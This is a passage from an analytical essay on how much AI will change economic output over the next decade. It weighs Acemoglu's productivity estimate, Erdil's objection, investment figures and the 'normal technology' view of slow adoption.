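| Automating every exposed task is worth the cost | 3% |
| AI saves 90% of labour costs instead of 30% | 2.1% |
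| All three changes | 27% |

The last row is only a rough guide, since this kind of multiplication is accurate only for small savings. But it shows that Acemoglu's forecast and a forecast of economic upheaval can come from the same formula.

The 23 percent is the weakest of the four numbers because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm typically had to pay for a system fitted to its own needs, such as a camera that inspects loaves in a bakery. A firm that wants help with its letters can rent an existing language model, and the price of using a model of any given quality has been falling steeply.

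Erdil's objection is more basic. Step 1 lists only the tasks that AI could do when the list was made. It leaves out the tasks AI will learn to do over the next ten years, where Erdil expects most of the gain. He accepts the result as a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better" (an LLM is a large language model). An economist using the same method in 2016 would have counted only the gains from uses such as voice assistants and fraud alerts.

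The objection is right about the list, but the last decade makes it a less convincing argument for a large effect on output. In that time AI acquired the kind of new abilities that Erdil describes, from writing essays to programming, yet the gains from using them are still hard to see in the statistics. New abilities may be necessary for a large effect, but they were not enough to produce one within the decade in which they appeared.

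Investors evidently expect more from AI than Acemoglu does. Spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, which Furman puts at 2½ percent of GDP. On the same scale, Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.7 percent of GDP is about $235 billion a year. At that rate, the American economy would take more than forty years to gain as much as Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to invest by 2032. However, some of the revenue will come from customers abroad, and investors can be wrong.

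Even 0.7 percent would be enough to make the steady-progress claim true, though, if "change" means change in output. It is slightly more than the 0.6 percent that building and share prices have added so far, and probably more than the use of AI has added. The next decade's change would therefore be about as large as the last one's, even under a forecast that people cite as a reason to expect little from AI.

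### Whether people set the pace

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a general explanation for the slow effects in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They called AI "normal" because they expected it to change the world through the same slow steps as electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations then rearrange themselves to get the benefit. Inventing methods faster does little to speed up that reorganisation.

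Electricity is the standard example. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been, kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the floor to suit the work instead of the shafts. That required new buildings, new training and managers who thought differently, and it took about forty years from the first power stations.

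Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits on adopting AI are stricter where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital can't release a faulty diagnostic system and fix it after complaints, as a company can with a photo app. It has to gather evidence from patients, which means waiting to see whether they get better or worse.

In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani restated the view for a world with much stronger models in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work, which fits the results from OpenAI and Epoch AI.

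Even at OpenAI, where the tools are free to staff, people differ greatly in how much they use them. Fortune reports that a few users seem comfortable running many agents at once, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. According to EconoTimes, the typical researcher's agent use in October 2026 was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, compared with $23,000 at the 90th percentile. If access to good models were the main limit on use, the gap between colleagues should be much smaller.

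The usual reply is that AI differs from electricity because it can help with its own adoption. An agent might be able to rewrite a firm's old software, prepare its records and teach its staff, whereas a motor couldn't redesign the factory. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* extends this argument. It concedes that regulation, politics and worries about jobs will slow AI down, but only "for a while". In the past, people whose jobs became obsolete moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, but at some point AI may learn the new jobs faster than they can.

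OpenAI also provides a small example of this. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers with technical problems, but they stopped because agents now handle much of that work. New firms could also skip the slow step of reorganizing, since a company that starts with agents has no old departments to rearrange. If it is much cheaper than its rivals, it can replace them without waiting for them to change.

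But AI does not yet adapt in the way the reply requires. A reader of the Second Thoughts essay commented that when a model can't do a job, there is usually little a user can do except wait for a better one. The commenter's father wanted to transcribe handwritten documents. GPT-4o produced random letters, which no effort by the family could have fixed, but Gemini 3 did it well enough to be useful. The essay also calls claims of a revolution in the next few years unrealistic, and predicts that AI will become more adaptable than people within decades. So it gives a reason to doubt that human institutions will set the pace forever, but little reason to expect them to stop doing so by 2036.

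### If models stopped improving

The normal-technology view lends some support to the steady-progress claim. If AI's effects take decades to arrive, most of the effects of existing models are still to come, and the next decade might bring more change than the last even if nobody built a better model.

The condition for this is fairly weak. Let E be the total effect that today's models would eventually have, and let f be the share of it that has arrived by a given year. The last decade brought E × f(2026), because almost none of it had arrived in 2016. The next brings E × (f(2036) − f(2026)). The second amount is larger whenever

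f(2036) > 2 × f(2026).

The comparison doesn't depend on how useful today's models are, because the change in each decade is a share of the same total effect. If a tenth of that effect has arrived by now, the next decade will bring more change than the last as long as more than a fifth has arrived by 2036.

The evidence suggests that f is still low. The Federal Reserve (2026) says that general-purpose technologies, which eventually affect most of the economy, typically attract heavy investment before they produce measurable productivity gains. Most firms barely use AI, and the agents that can work for hours are about a year old. A firm that starts using them in 2029 will be adopting technology that already exists. The LEAP experts forecast that AI use will reach 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, about three times the share at the end of 2025, although they assumed that models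 would keep improving.

The true f may also be higher than it looks. Programmers, translators and customer-service departments may have adopted AI first because it suits them best, and other firms may be holding back for good reasons. If today's models can't meet Epoch AI's standard on any of its remaining tasks, many firms that try them will give up, and waiting won't change that. In that case E is small for today's models, and much of it has already arrived. Acemoglu's method is useful here because abilities stand still, so Erdil's objection that it counts only existing abilities doesn't apply. The method gives 0.7 percent with assumptions from before the first agents, and a few percent with more generous ones.

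A halt in progress would also reduce growth from the AI investment boom. Companies are spending $840 billion a year largely because they expect better models and more customers. Without that expectation, they would build less and their shares would fall. In Furman's model, the effect is roughly the boom in reverse, but faster, with growth about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. For output to gain as much from AI as it did in the last ten years, use of existing models would have to make up that loss, then add another 0.6 percent plus whatever use has contributed since 2016.
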